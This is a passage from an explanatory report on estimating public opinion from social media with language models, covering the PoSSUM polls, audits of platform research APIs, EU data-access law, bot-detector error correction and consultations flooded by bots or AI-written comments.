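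The model's guesses about users' backgrounds were often doubtful. No one knew the users' true characteristics, so Cerina and Duch compared the model's guesses with those of paid workers who read the same accounts. They estimated that in a sample of 1,000, using GPT-3.5 in place of a person would move about 590 users into the top income bracket, over $100,000, and reclassify 183 non-graduates as graduates. Mistakes like these carry over into the reweighting.

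GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so it included the national election result. Cerina and Duch consider it far-fetched that the model would adjust its labels for individual users to match that result, but they don't rule it out.

### A live test in 2024

The next election was a cleaner test because Cerina's PoSSUM protocol used a version of GPT-4o whose training had ended in October 2023. Cerina and Duch also published estimates during the campaign, which answers Gayo-Avello's main objection. Each poll had five steps.

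1. Cerina searched X for recent posts that named the candidates. He ran separate searches on trending topics, such as sport, to reach people who pay less attention to politics.
2. The model filtered out organisations, bots and people outside the United States. It also estimated each user's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote, so that the program could skip users from groups that were already full.
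3. The program collected the latest 20 posts from each remaining user, or 40 if the user came from a trending topic.
4. The model read the profile, picture and posts, then filled in a survey on the user's behalf, including a 2024 vote. It had to explain each answer before choosing it. It also scored from 0 to 100 how speculative the answer was.
5. Cerina used regression and poststratification to turn the answers into estimates for each state and for the country.

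The final poll covered about 1,050 users in late October. It gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and predicted the correct winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC), missing only Nevada. Most of these contests were easy to predict because most states vote for the same party every time. Repeating the 2020 winners would have given the right result in 45. The other six switched from Democratic to Republican, and PoSSUM predicted five of them correctly.

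PoSSUM's errors in the state margins were about as large as the average pollster's. In the states it had in common with each pollster, its errors were half a point smaller than those of the New York Times and Siena, and 2.2 points larger than those of AtlasIntel, one of the most accurate firms that year. Its typical error was 7.3 points across all states, but only about 3 points in the seven most competitive ones. This is impressive for a method that never asked anyone a question and whose data from X cost about $200 per poll.

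The uncertainty estimates were much less reliable. Cerina calculated a range for each state that should have contained the true margin 90% of the time, but it did so only 61% of the time. The poll also underestimated the national shift towards the Republicans since 2020, putting it at 2.5 points when it was 5.9.

The results for particular groups were sometimes far off. Conventional polls showed Hispanic voters moving 18.9 points towards the Republicans, while PoSSUM found a shift of only 1.1 points. Cerina suggests that the model relied on stereotypes and may have labelled conservative Hispanic users as white. If so, the people who had changed their votes were left out of the Hispanic group. A summary of "what Hispanic users are saying" could fail in the same way, and there would be no election result to reveal the error.

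PoSSUM also overestimated minor candidates, on average across states by 3.6 points for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and 3 points for Cornel West. One possible reason is that people who discuss politics on X are unusually keen on outsiders. Another is that the model's training data ended when Kennedy was still doing well in polls, long before he withdrew and endorsed Trump.

The 2024 results would be little help to a campaign tracking changes in opinion. For nearly every group of voters, PoSSUM's estimates across its five polls were more likely to move in the opposite direction from the polling average than in the same direction. Surveys by YouGov, an established pollster, also did poorly on this test, so five small polls may be too few to judge by.

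It is also hard to tell how much of PoSSUM's accuracy came from the posts. The statistical model included each state's 2020 result, and one of Cerina's four ways of prompting GPT-4o also supplied it. The published estimates included answers that GPT-4o had rated highly speculative, meaning it had found little or no relevant information about the user. Those answers largely reflected GPT-4o's assumptions about how such a person would vote. Running the same procedure without the posts would show how much they contribute.

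Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic survey data had a typical error of 8.3 points across 14 Senate races, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages on the same day. Verasight sells real surveys, so it has an interest in this result. Synthetic data need not draw on anyone's posts, so this is at best an indirect test of methods like PoSSUM.

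Conventional polls also had problems. Stanton (2026), in *Trump questions midterm election results over "wrong" polls amid blue wave*, reports that the final polling average had Democrats ahead by 8.8 points nationally, while their lead in the count was about 13 points on 9 November, with some votes still to be counted. A method based on posts can therefore be far from perfect and still compete with conventional polls.

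Elections are unusually well suited to weighting because past votes strongly predict future ones and official results show how many people cast them in every state. A council studying a road charge has no earlier vote on the charge to weight by, and it may never hold a vote that would show whether its estimate was right.

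## Audits of what platforms let outsiders collect

Cerina could run a poll on about $200 worth of posts because X sold them. Other analysts also depend on what a platform supplies or what a program can copy from its pages. Posts reach a language model by five main routes, each with its own gaps.

| Route | How it works | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Free or paid API | The analyst's program requests posts, up to a quota | Posts beyond the quota, and posts that disappeared before the request |
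| Research API | Approved researchers request posts under a contract | Depending on the platform: small accounts, users under 18, live streams, very new posts and deleted posts |
| Licensed feed | A platform or reseller supplies posts in bulk for a fee | Whatever the contract leaves out, which readers of the summary rarely learn |
| Scraping | A program copies pages as a visitor's browser receives them | Posts behind login walls, posts already deleted, and posts the platform doesn't show that visitor |
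| Internal access | The platform's own model reads the platform's own data | Possibly very little, but outsiders can't see which posts the model used |

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) points out that commercial scraping firms routinely extract richer data than academics are allowed to use, and that platforms' own chatbots can reach more public content than vetted researchers can. Even a company with internal access has to choose which posts its model reads, as Weibo does.

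### Twitter's free sample and how it ended

For years, many studies of online opinion relied on Twitter's free streaming API, which sent researchers tweets matching their keywords as people posted them. If the matches exceeded about 1% of all tweets at that moment, Twitter sent only some of them, without explaining how it chose.

In 2013, Fred Morstatter and colleagues compared Twitter's free stream with the "firehose", its expensive feed of every public tweet. They collected tweets about Syria from both for four weeks. The free stream contained a little over 40% of the firehose's tweets but around 90% of those tagged with a location, so it wasn't a random selection. It was a reasonable guide to a long list of popular hashtags but could be wrong about the top few. Random samples from the firehose did better.

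A random 40% of more than a million tweets would be large enough for almost any summary, but the free stream wasn't a random sample. Nobody could tell this from the stream alone, and few researchers could afford the firehose, Twitter's full feed, to check it against.

Twitter withdrew free API access for academic researchers in 2023, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. X, formerly Twitter, now charges $5,000 a month or more for its "Pro" API. Boutopoulou was also the lead author of a British taskforce's report on access to social media data. The taskforce gathered evidence for a year and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving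 access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

### Two accounts and two elections

Bekavac and Mayer tested the official research tools of Meta and TikTok by recording the posts shown to a user and then requesting those posts through the tools. They set up one account on Instagram, which Meta owns, and one on TikTok. A program scrolled through each account's recommended posts and saved everything the platform sent to the browser.

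The Instagram account browsed the Explore feed from 16 July to 6 November 2024, covering the American presidential election. The TikTok account browsed the For You feed from 8 January to 25 February 2025, covering the German federal election. Both feeds recommend public posts to people outside the poster's network.

Each account began by following political accounts. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then scored every post for relevance to the election, and the program liked the high-scoring posts, which influenced what the platform recommended next. About 41% of the Instagram feed and 10% of the TikTok feed was political. Bekavac and Mayer kept the non-political posts in the comparison too. They collected over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours of scrolling.

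Bekavac and Mayer could easily find the same posts again on TikTok, because each video has a number that works in the research API. Meta's research tool, the Content Library, replaces names and post numbers with its own identifiers to protect privacy, so the researchers had to match Instagram posts by account, caption and date. They checked 114 posts with duplicate or empty captions by hand.

Researchers could retrieve about 75% of the posts in the TikTok feed and 50% of those in the Instagram feed. Meta's minimum follower count could explain nearly all of the missing Instagram posts. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. It has since lowered the threshold twice, so Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of the posts in their feed each threshold would exclude.

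| Minimum followers | When Meta introduced it | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before the study | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | 11 November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | 10 November 2025 | 2.47% |

The 49.35% therefore reflects the old rule, and the overall figure of 50% seems to as well. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) repeats the 49.35% without mentioning the lower thresholds, so a reader could easily mistake it for the current figure. For this feed, the current rule would exclude about one post in 40. The old figure still matters when reading studies of Instagram from before the change.

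TikTok has no follower threshold, but its research API leaves out creators under 18. That would exclude five creators, who made only 0.64% of the posts in the TikTok feed. It would presumably exclude a much larger share in a study of what teenagers think about their schools.

### What disappeared within weeks

Bekavac and Mayer also checked how many of the TikTok posts were still online. By 17 February 2025, 17.7% were gone, and by 4 March, 23.3% were. Depending on the date of the check, between 32.5% and 42% of the missing posts had already passed 100,000 plays, and between 7% and 9.6% had passed a million.

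At the last check, 46% of political posts had disappeared, compared with 21% of other posts. Bekavac and Palmieri write that posts often became inaccessible because they broke TikTok's terms of service. The audit can't establish this because TikTok gives no reasons. It could record a post as deleted or unavailable, but not whether a moderator or the author had removed it.

It is also unclear which posts counted as political. Bekavac and Mayer instructed the language model to score TikTok videos on whether they promoted Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. Videos that rejected the AfD or didn't mention it were meant to score zero. If the same scores decided which posts counted as political, the 46% may mostly describe posts about one party, many of them favourable to it. The figure would then be a poor estimate for political posts in general, but more worrying for anyone summarising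 opinion on the AfD, because the party's supporters would be losing posts much faster than average.

Neither TikTok's research API nor Meta's library supplies Stories or live streams, even Stories that users have pinned to their profiles. Instagram Stories usually vanish after 24 hours and live streams last only as long as the broadcast, while new material can take up to 48 hours to appear in TikTok's API and up to four days to appear in Meta's library if the account is new. Bekavac and Mayer's program didn't record these formats either, so the audit can't show how much political discussion takes place in them.

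### Fewer details and weekly quotas

The posts that researchers can retrieve lack much of their context. In July 2023, other researchers found that a browser receives 186 data fields when it loads a TikTok video, and that the research API supplies 32 of them. Bekavac and Mayer made a similar count for one Instagram post and found 236 fields in the browser, 100 in Meta's research API and 14 in the library's ordinary search page.

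Many of the missing fields would be no use for summarising opinions, but others could be valuable, including fields that seem to record paid partnerships, limits on sharing or the detection of AI-generated material. Meta doesn't document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to infer their meaning from their names. Without data on paid partnerships, a model may mistake a paid endorsement for an ordinary user's opinion. TikTok's view counts can also be up to ten days out of date, which is a problem for an analyst who selects posts by popularity.

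Quotas make it hard to study replies, where many people express their opinions. Meta lets a researcher make 1,000 queries and retrieve 500,000 comments a week. The ten most commented posts in the two feeds had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each. Under Meta's quota, collecting every comment on the most commented post would take more than six weeks.

Researchers generally have to analyse the data inside systems that the platforms control or approve. They often need permission to run their code, and a reviewer checks the results before they leave the system. These rules would make it hard to send posts to a commercial language model that runs elsewhere.

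### A larger test of TikTok

One account per platform is enough to show that research APIs omit posts that users see, but not what share of all posts they omit or how much would be missing from most people's feeds. Both accounts posed as adult men in Switzerland who were interested in another country's election. Bekavac and Mayer argue that this doesn't limit their findings, because they were comparing two views of the same posts, not imitating a typical user. But the size of the gap depends on which posts the account saw. An API that excludes accounts with few followers would omit almost nothing from a feed full of celebrities, but might omit nearly everything from a feed of neighbours discussing a road charge.

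The two accounts also can't separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the election, because each platform was paired with a different election. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that platforms may moderate more strictly during elections, so posts might stay up longer at other times.

*TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger and more varied set of posts. Its researchers had links to about 260,000 videos, taken from viewing records that TikTok users had donated. The API initially returned nothing for 70,239 of these videos. The researchers then scraped TikTok's website to find out which of the missing videos were still public.

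About 36% of the missing videos were no longer public. Repeated requests recovered another 18%. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of all the donated videos, were public but unavailable through the API.

Part of the trouble was a fault in the API. Researchers can request 100 videos at once, but if some were no longer public, the API sometimes left out public ones too. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues switched to requesting videos one at a time. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, checking the remaining 32,000 videos twice would have taken about 64 days.

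Some of the gaps had identifiable causes. According to TikTok's documentation, the API excludes Canadian creators, so a summary of Canadian opinion based on it would omit them. Almost 10,000 of the videos that the API failed to return were advertisements, and leaving them out probably makes a summary of public opinion more accurate. TikTok's announcements were missing too, including a video with over 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a proposed American ban. But there was no clear explanation for the absence of about 21% of the missing videos, or 6% of all those donated.

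Entrena-Serrano and colleagues also tested ten videos from each of 339 creators whose videos had appeared in the German For You feed. All ten were available through TikTok's API for 69% of the creators. None were available for five creators, including the British newspaper The Sun, with 30 million followers, and Barstool Sports, with 47 million. TikTok's API therefore leaves out some of the largest accounts, whereas Meta's threshold gives large accounts too much weight.

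### How missing posts change a summary

Missing posts skew an estimate of opinion if one side's posts are more likely to be missing than the other's. This is the same problem Meng described, occurring at a later stage.

Meta's old follower threshold could skew a summary of what people were saying. Suppose that 1,000 posts discuss a new tax, and half come from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which belong to politicians, news outlets and celebrities. If 70% of the posts from these large accounts support the tax and 40% of the posts from smaller accounts do, support across the whole conversation is 55%. A summary based on Meta's full-access data would put it at 70% and miss any argument that only ordinary users were making.

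Posts that disappear can create a false trend. Suppose supporters and opponents of the tax each write 100 posts a week and nobody changes their mind. Opponents' posts are angrier, so more of them break the platform's rules or later embarrass their authors. Suppose also that 21% of supportive posts and 46% of opposing posts disappear within a few weeks, rates borrowed from the TikTok audit.

| | Supportive posts remaining | Opposing posts remaining | Share in favour |
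|---|---|---|---|
| Two months ago | 79 | 54 | 59% |
| This week | 100 | 100 | 50% |

An analyst who collects everything today would see support fall by nine points. A language model asked what had changed might report a growing backlash and quote some of this week's angriest posts as evidence. If the analyst had collected posts every week as they appeared, they would have measured support at 50% throughout.

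These stances are invented. Neither audit compared the opinions in missing posts with those in the posts that remained, so the direction and size of the error in a real summary are unknown. The audits do show that a corpus can lose a large share of its posts for reasons that may well be related to what the posts express.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets rules for online platforms, and the strictest apply only to services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines.

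Article 40(12) of the Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to publicly accessible data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public, which researchers must apply for through national regulators. The rules for these applications came into force on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*.

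Under both provisions, researchers can collect posts only if they are independent of commercial interests and their work helps people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or civic discourse. An academic studying whether opinion summaries mislead voters might qualify, but a company that sells such summaries would not.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for its failures on researcher access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's findings. For the first five months after the duty to give researchers access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees assessed them, all part-time. The Commission also objected to X's narrow view of who was eligible,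 its low quotas and its ban on scraping.

X interpreted the law as covering only research "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission rejected this, reasoning that a study of elections worldwide could help explain threats to European ones. It also decided that researchers don't have to live in the EU or belong to an institution to request public data.

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act. *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X will process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop prohibiting them by contract from scraping public data. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the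 plan insufficient, mainly because of its auditing arrangements, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

Bekavac and Palmieri think the plan is a real improvement but doubt it will produce complete data. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and nothing in the plan stops it from excluding small accounts or removing fields. X could also drop its contractual ban on scraping and still block researchers' programs by technical means. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare what the API supplies with what users see, as their own research did, and not just check that X has an application form and a fee waiver.

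In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced provisional findings against both companies over researcher access. Neither has received a final decision yet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok is violating Digital Services Act*, the Commission was concerned that TikTok's burdensome procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

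Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising in December 2025, while the investigation into its data access continued. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation, and closed two lines of inquiry into the company. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) does not identify those inquiries. The findings on researcher access remain unresolved, according to Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026).

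### Privacy, security and the right to delete

Platforms have some good reasons for restricting access. They have to protect users' privacy, and Bekavac and Mayer accept that measures against scraping help to prevent malicious data collection. X cited data protection when it turned down researchers outside the EU. The Commission replied that X is responsible for making such transfers comply with EU privacy law and can't use the transfers as a reason to refuse.

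X's appeal to confidentiality is weak because, as Bekavac and Palmieri point out, the company was selling equivalent access to anyone who could pay $5,000 a month. They want everything a platform recommends to users to count as public, with safeguards on how researchers handle it. To address security concerns, Bekavac and Mayer suggest that platforms could let approved researchers scrape from registered accounts or known internet addresses, so they could keep blocking everyone else.

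Deleted posts are a harder problem. Meta sends researchers lists of posts no longer available and requires them to delete their copies, while TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days. A person who regrets an angry post has good reason to want it removed from researchers' files too, but if researchers comply, nobody can later reconstruct the conversation or check a summary against the posts it described.

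For opinion summaries, a partial solution may be to have a model label each post's stance soon after collection, then keep the totals and discard the text. This would preserve the balance of opinion at the time, but later readers couldn't check whether the model had labelled the posts correctly.

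## Measurements and cases of fake and machine-written contributions

Besides losing posts, a corpus can gain contributions that don't belong in a count of opinions. News reports often call these "AI bots", a phrase that lumps together software that poses as people, organised campaigns that recruit real people, and real people who write with a chatbot's help.

Suppose the council in the road-charge town invites comments on the charge and receives 100 in favour. Those comments could have come about in several ways.

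| How the 100 comments came about | Did a real person choose to send each one? | What goes wrong in a count of supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A program submits them under invented names | No | The count includes 100 people who don't exist |
| A campaign submits them under residents' names without asking | No | The count includes 100 residents who may disagree |
| A campaign persuades 100 supporters to send its template | Yes | Nothing, though supporters are now more likely to comment than opponents |
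| 100 supporters ask a chatbot to word their own opinions | Yes | Nothing, unless the chatbot changes what they mean |

Whether a machine wrote a comment is a poor test of whether to count it. A resident who writes poorly may need a language model to express a sincere opinion, and a program can submit the same sentence 100 times without using one.

Template campaigns mainly distort the arguments. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual e-cigarette users' responses to an Australian consultation contained template text from an astroturfing campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. If the senders were real, an analyst should count them as people who took the campaign's side, but not as people who each came up with the same arguments.

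Payment makes it harder to tell whether a response is sincere. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, Government told* (2024) reports an allegation that a company used financial incentives to get submissions to an Irish consultation, which received 15,821 responses. The government department running it took people's word that they lived in Ireland and had not collected identifying information, so it couldn't identify any response as fraudulent.

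### Why a flagged account may well belong to a person

To remove bots or machine-written posts, analysts usually run a detector, a program that estimates how likely each account or text is to be automated. Detectors miss some bots and wrongly flag some people, and when bots are rare, most flagged accounts can be genuine.

Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss a proposal and 5% of them are bots. A detector flags 80% of the bots (its *sensitivity*) and 5% of the real people (its *false-alarm rate*).

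| | Bots | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Accounts the detector flags | 400 | 475 | 875 |

The detector flags 8.75% of accounts, and only 46% of those are bots. An analyst who deleted every flagged account would remove 475 people and keep 100 bots. If the wrongly flagged people were mostly on one side, perhaps because its supporters were all pasting the same template, deleting them would also skew the balance of opinion among the people who remained.

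The analyst can still recover the true share of bots. The flagged accounts consist of the bots that the detector caught and the people it flagged by mistake:

share flagged = share of bots × sensitivity + (1 − share of bots) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives:

share of bots = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 5%. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which of the 875 accounts are bots.

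The correction also requires accurate error rates. If the detector actually flagged 8% of people, it would flag 11.6% of all accounts. An analyst who assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% would estimate that 8.8% of accounts were bots. False alarms matter much less when bots are common. If half the accounts were bots and the error rates matched those in the table, 94% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

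### How much online text is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) probably has the best estimate for the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

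Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector error with a more elaborate version of the formula above. They estimated false-alarm rates from pages collected before 2022, when hardly any text was machine-written, and sensitivity from texts of known origin. The error rates depended heavily on the material. One detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English. If a quarter of a set of such pages were machine-written, Binoculars would correctly flag less than 4% of the set. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars only on English pages.

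The 24% is a share of web pages, many of which express no opinion on public affairs. The estimate reaches 27.5% among the least connected domains, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. It is 11.6% among the few hundred most connected domains, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union. The study also does not distinguish between pages that a model wrote from scratch and pages that a person wrote and a model edited.

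The evidence for discussion forums is older, and the shares are lower. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined comments from 51 large Reddit communities between January 2022 and December 2024. The monthly share they identified as machine-written never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics. The highest monthly share was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. Discussion communities had the lowest rates, and La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go there to express their own views.

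These estimates are deliberately cautious. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave that a probability of at least 99%. They also excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because detectors are unreliable on short texts. Excluding these left about 9 million of the 38 million comments collected, so the study can't show how much of Reddit's shorter conversation was machine-written.

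A strict threshold can still produce false alarms. La Cava and colleagues report consistently high rates of machine-written text on r/teenagers in every period they analysed, but their data begin almost eleven months before ChatGPT's release. Few teenagers could have been using language models then, so some of those detections may be mistakes. The data end in 2024, so the study's figures are probably too low for Reddit today.

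Machine-written text seems to be much more common on LinkedIn. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, cite an outside estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts there. Their own study covers 995,629 posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. They scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. American authors with at least two posts averaged 0.49, which does not mean that AI wrote 49% of their posts.

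Wu and colleagues show how AI use could affect a summary even if every author is real. They ranked authors by average AI score and found that those in the top fifth averaged 5.3 posts over nine months, compared with 3.9 in the bottom fifth. A tally of posts would therefore give authors in the top fifth 36% more weight, on average, than those in the bottom fifth. Counting each author once would remove this difference.

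AI-assisted posts also attracted slightly more attention. When Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author, each increase of 0.1 in the AI score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments, which would amount to about 16% across the whole scale. Most of this association was due to the posts being longer and containing fewer links. A summary based on popular posts would therefore tend to favour AI-assisted ones slightly. The effect may be smaller in political summaries, because politics made up 1.6% of heavy AI users' posts, compared with 5.9% of light users'.

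None of these three studies measures bots. Researchers can test a detector of machine-written text on material from before 2022, but they have no comparable bot-free period for testing a bot detector, because bots were active long before then. In 2017, Onur Varol and colleagues estimated that between 9% and 15% of active English-speaking Twitter accounts were bots. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser later tested Botometer, a widely used bot detector from the same line of research, on accounts already known to be human or bot. It misclassified many of them, and its scores changed over time.

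Security companies publish larger numbers, but these are best treated as commercial claims because the companies sell protection against bots. One of them, Imperva, announced in 2025 that automated programs had produced 51% of web traffic in 2024. Web traffic consists of requests to web servers, and many of these come from search engines and price-checking programs that never post anything. Platforms, by contrast, have an incentive to report low numbers. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users. An analyst can't reliably use either figure to correct a summary of posts about a particular issue.

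### When AI editing changes what a post says

A chatbot that only fixes the grammar of a post doesn't change the opinion recorded in the corpus, but if it also makes a hesitant post sound enthusiastic, a stance classifier may misclassify the author's position.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) mathematically models how such edits could spread through a social network. It builds on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly update their opinions by combining what they originally thought with what they hear from others. In the new version, a function, *f*, turns a person's actual opinion into the opinion that others perceive in their post. Without AI, the two opinions are the same.

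Suppose 0 means total opposition to the road charge and 1 means total support. Everyone starts at 0.5, and everyone's posts go through a writing assistant that makes them 0.1 more favourable. In each round, people give equal weight to their original opinion and to the posts they read.

| Round | Opinion before posting | Opinion in the posts | Opinion after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
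| 2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Eventually | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Opinions settle when another round no longer changes them. If *x* is the final opinion, then *x* = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (*x* + 0.1), which gives 0.6. The edit adds 0.1, so the posts express 0.7, which is 0.2 above the starting opinion of 0.5. Half of that increase is a real change in people's opinions, and half is the gap between their opinions and their posts. A faithful summary of the posts would report support of 0.7, although people's actual support is 0.6.

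These numbers are invented. If the assistant edited only a quarter of posts, the effect would be smaller, with opinions settling at about 0.525 and the average post at 0.55. Edits in opposite directions could also cancel out. The effect depends on many people using assistants that lean the same way, which is plausible when a few companies supply most of them.

A detector can't reveal this problem because it estimates whether AI edited a post, not what the post said before. Researchers need the original drafts, but platforms and analysts usually see only the finished version.

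### The British vaping consultation

From 12 October to 6 December 2023, the British government asked the public about plans to phase out smoking and restrict vapes. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care concluded that bots had submitted 90,835 of them, or 76%, and excluded those from its analysis.

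Among the remaining respondents who answered the question on restrictions, 79.6% agreed that the sale and supply of disposable vapes should be restricted, 18% disagreed and 2.4% didn't know.

In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the flagged responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), they calculated that 81.3% would have appeared to *disagree* with the restrictions if the department had counted everything. The figures are consistent if roughly 27,000 of the 27,921 valid respondents answered the question. Reporting the result both with and without the suspect responses would have shown readers how much it depended on the filter.

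Maani and Gilmore obtained details of the flagged responses through a freedom of information request. None contained written comments. All but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. The same number said they had heard about the consultation on social media. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that almost all of the responses focused on the single question about disposable vapes.

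The department's reasons for excluding them sound strong. It reported that the data were incompatible with the route genuine respondents took through the form, that many responses were duplicates, and that they often arrived at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses. But nobody outside the department has verified the classification. The department refused Maani and Gilmore's first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request that included technical and demographic data, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released a summary table and a file of the answers.

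Those answers alone can't prove that no real people were involved. If a social media campaign had offered a button that sent a ready-made objection through the campaign's own computers, thousands of real people could have produced identical answers from a few internet addresses. No evidence suggests that this happened. The department called its identification unambiguous, but it withheld the records that could settle the matter.

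The sender of the vaping responses is also unknown. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and point to the tobacco industry's record, but they state that they can't attribute the responses to anyone. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, campaigns generated 665,989 of 668,433 responses. The vaping consultation asked respondents to declare links to the tobacco industry but not to the vaping industry. Of those who declared tobacco links and answered the question, 64% supported restrictions on disposable vapes, though someone running a covert campaign would be unlikely to declare such links.

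Nothing in the published data indicates that the sender used a language model, and a short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times. Maani and Gilmore describe the episode only as automated interference. But Bowthorpe (2026) writes in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* that AI bots created the responses, and The Guardian called the episode an attempt to use AI to derail health policy.

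A language model that summarised only the written comments would have been unaffected, since the flagged responses had no comments. The department used a program that grouped the comments by the words they shared, and officials then reviewed the groups. If the bots had gone unnoticed, the department's report would have shown a large majority against restrictions alongside comments mostly from people in favour, and that mismatch might have raised suspicion. A sender trying this today could have a language model write 90,000 different comments to match the fake responses.

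A department spokesperson said that the controls had worked effectively. Maani responds to such reassurances by saying that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The responses left after filtering were also unrepresentative of the population, since people aged 45 to 54 made up 24.3% of individual respondents but 13.2% of the population.

### Philip Morris and the European Union

A later European Commission consultation on tighter rules for tobacco, vapes and nicotine pouches drew about 80,000 comments. Unlike the British responses, these contained text, which aroused suspicion. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer ran some 65,000 of the comments, from 15 countries, through the AI-text detector Pangram. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, about 30% appeared to be AI-written overall, and 71% in the Netherlands.

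Detector error is unlikely to explain such high shares. With the error rates from the earlier example, a flagged share of 30% would become 33% after correction, and a flagged share of 71% would become 88%. Pangram's actual error rates on these comments may differ, but false alarms would have to be extremely common to account for most of the flagged comments.

The anti-smoking organisation Génération Sans Tabac reports in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* that the investigation traced almost all the AI-written responses to one tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. It adds that the campaign, "Your Voice Your Choice", mentioned the company only in small print. Posters in tobacco shops carried a code people could scan with their phones. The tool asked them multiple-choice questions, offered to write a comment in the first person, and let them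 send it to the Commission. Dutch users sent comments this way more than 700 times.

DutchNews calls these responses fake, but its description suggests that real people scanned the code, answered the questions and pressed send. That is quite different from a program inventing respondents. If each user sent one comment and agreed with it, a count of people would be accurate. The count would still overrepresent smokers and vapers, because the company advertised in tobacco shops and emailed its own customers.

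The more serious question is whether the tool influenced what people said. A group of Dutch lung specialists complained that it helped opponents of regulation build their arguments but offered nothing to supporters. Philip Morris denied steering the responses. It said it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable and regarded the campaign as a legitimate contribution to the democratic process. Comparing users' multiple-choice answers with the comments would help show whether the tool influenced them.

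AI-written comments are also harder to group than the Australian templates. A simple text search can find copied sentences, but if a tool words every comment differently, a language model summarising them may present one company's arguments as the independent views of thousands of citizens. The Commission said it was very concerned and would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses, but it is hard to see how it could discount the company's wording without also discounting the people who sent it.

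### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

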